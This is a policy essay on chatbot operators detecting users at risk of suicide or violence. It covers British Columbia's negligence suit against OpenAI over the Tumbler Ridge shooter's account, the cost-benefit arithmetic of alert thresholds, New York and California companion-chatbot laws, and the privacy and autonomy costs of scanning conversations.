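British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that the province accuses the company of negligence and alleges that its leaders rejected their review team's advice to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI called the Tumbler Ridge shooting "an unspeakable tragedy" and said it remained committed to working with governments and the police. A week earlier, it had asked the court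 to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and families, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. This argument does not address whether the company should have called the police.

The case doesn't show the error rates of OpenAI's detector. The automated system correctly flagged the account, and the disputed mistake was the later decision not to refer it. One missed attacker isn't enough to calculate the error rates of that decision either. Its sensitivity depends on how many other attackers the company did or didn't refer, and its specificity on how many harmless people it left alone. The public heard about this account because of what its owner did, whereas users who wrote equally alarming things and never hurt anyone don't make the news.

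Suppose that reviewers see 1,000 accounts as alarming as this one, and that one of the users goes on to commit a mass shooting. The probability for each account is 0.1%, so referring them all makes sense only if $B$ is at least 999 times $C$. That ratio could be reasonable when many lives are at stake and the police begin with a discreet enquiry, but it would be much harder to defend if they began with an armed raid. $B$ also depends on how likely the police are to prevent the attack. If a referral would prevent only one attack in four, the harm from an attack must be about 4,000 times the harm from a mistaken referral. These numbers are invented, but they show a weakness in any fixed standard of imminence and credibility, because the probability that justifies a call should be lower when the possible harm is greater.

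The families and the province object to what OpenAI did about one account after people had read it, so they don't need any of these rates to make their complaint. If the province can prove that trained reviewers recommended a referral, it hardly matters how often the software that first found the account is wrong. The court would have to decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty to act, whether its decision was unreasonable given what it knew in June 2025, and whether a call would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI might use figures about similar accounts to argue that its decision was reasonable at the time, but a good average record would not by itself excuse a careless decision about this one.

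The public hasn't seen the conversations, which are the most important evidence. Weichel reports that British Columbia asked OpenAI for them and that the company refused. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers who wanted to call the police saw a clear warning or made a good guess.

### What the law requires

Two US states require some chatbot operators to look for users at risk. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include such referrals when users express suicidal thoughts. Both laws apply to chatbots that can sustain something like a personal relationship, so they don't cover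 every customer-service bot.

The required response is the least burdensome in the table above. Neither law requires an operator to alert a user's family or the police, and both refer to what users express, not to a prediction of what they will do. An operator can therefore comply using a detector whose flags are mostly wrong, and under the threshold rule it should be willing to use one.

From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. SB 243 calls for evidence-based methods of measuring suicidal thoughts but sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. Like OpenAI's 200 police referrals, the count will be hard to interpret. A company could report twice as many referrals as its rival because it has more suicidal users, catches more of them or raises more false alarms. Regulators could distinguish these explanations if they also asked for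 the share of flags that clinicians confirmed in a random sample and the results of a search for missed cases.

Legal pressure can also distort the threshold. Under SB 243, people injured by a violation can sue, and in New York the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A company that fails to act may face lawsuits like British Columbia's, while most of the harm from a mistaken alert falls on the user. A company protecting itself would therefore count too little of $C$ and act at too low a probability. This does little harm if the company only shows a helpline number, but if it refers users to the police, it could lead to many visits to innocent people. A law that created a duty to report should therefore also require a second review and a way for people to challenge mistakes.

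### Privacy and autonomy

The threshold rule counts costs only for people whom the company flags, but a system that looks for suicidal users has to analyse everyone's conversations. If being watched costs each user $M$ on average, the expected gain per user, with base rate $\pi$, is

$$\pi\times\text{sensitivity}\times B-(1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})\times C-M$$

Among a million users with a base rate of 0.15%, the two-stage system above would confirm 1,350 suicidal users and about 420 who are not suicidal. If each had a trusted contact, messaging all the contacts would give a net benefit of 1,350 × 200 − 420 × 100, or about 228,000 units, which is 0.23 units for each of the million users. If being watched bothered the average user at least a quarter as much as an unneeded helpline number, the system would do more harm than good, even though 76% of its messages were justified.

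Defenders can reply that companies already scan conversations to enforce their rules, so looking for suicidal users adds little to $M$. This is a fair answer for a helpline number shown within the chat, because showing it doesn't require keeping a record or letting anyone else read the conversation. It is less convincing for a score that a company stores with someone's account, since other people may later want it. OpenAI says in its policy on government requests that it discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A user who confided in a chatbot during one bad month might reasonably object to the company keeping a record of it afterwards.

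Surveillance can also reduce the number of at-risk users a system detects. Suppose that 1,000 suicidal users confide in a chatbot and the system catches 900 of them. If a third of the users stop confiding because they fear an alert, it will catch 600. Those who stop confiding will also miss the helpline number and have one fewer place to talk. A company can't infer the size of this effect from the remaining conversations, so it would have to ask users what they hold back or compare groups with different alert settings.

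The objection from autonomy applies even when a flag is correct. An adult may want to talk about suicide without anyone intervening, and may think that a company has no business deciding who else should know. Trusted Contact largely meets this objection, because users choose to enrol, choose who is notified and can remove that person at any time. But isolated people, who may need help most, are the least likely to have someone to name. The user's consent matters less when they threaten somebody else, because the potential victim has not agreed to take the risk.

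Teenagers fall between these cases. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions whether their safety and privacy have to conflict, and notes that people have used child safety as a reason to weaken privacy protections. A company can sometimes protect both, for example by sending an alert without a transcript. It could also tell teenagers in advance what would trigger an alert, and let them name another trusted adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, in case the danger is at home.
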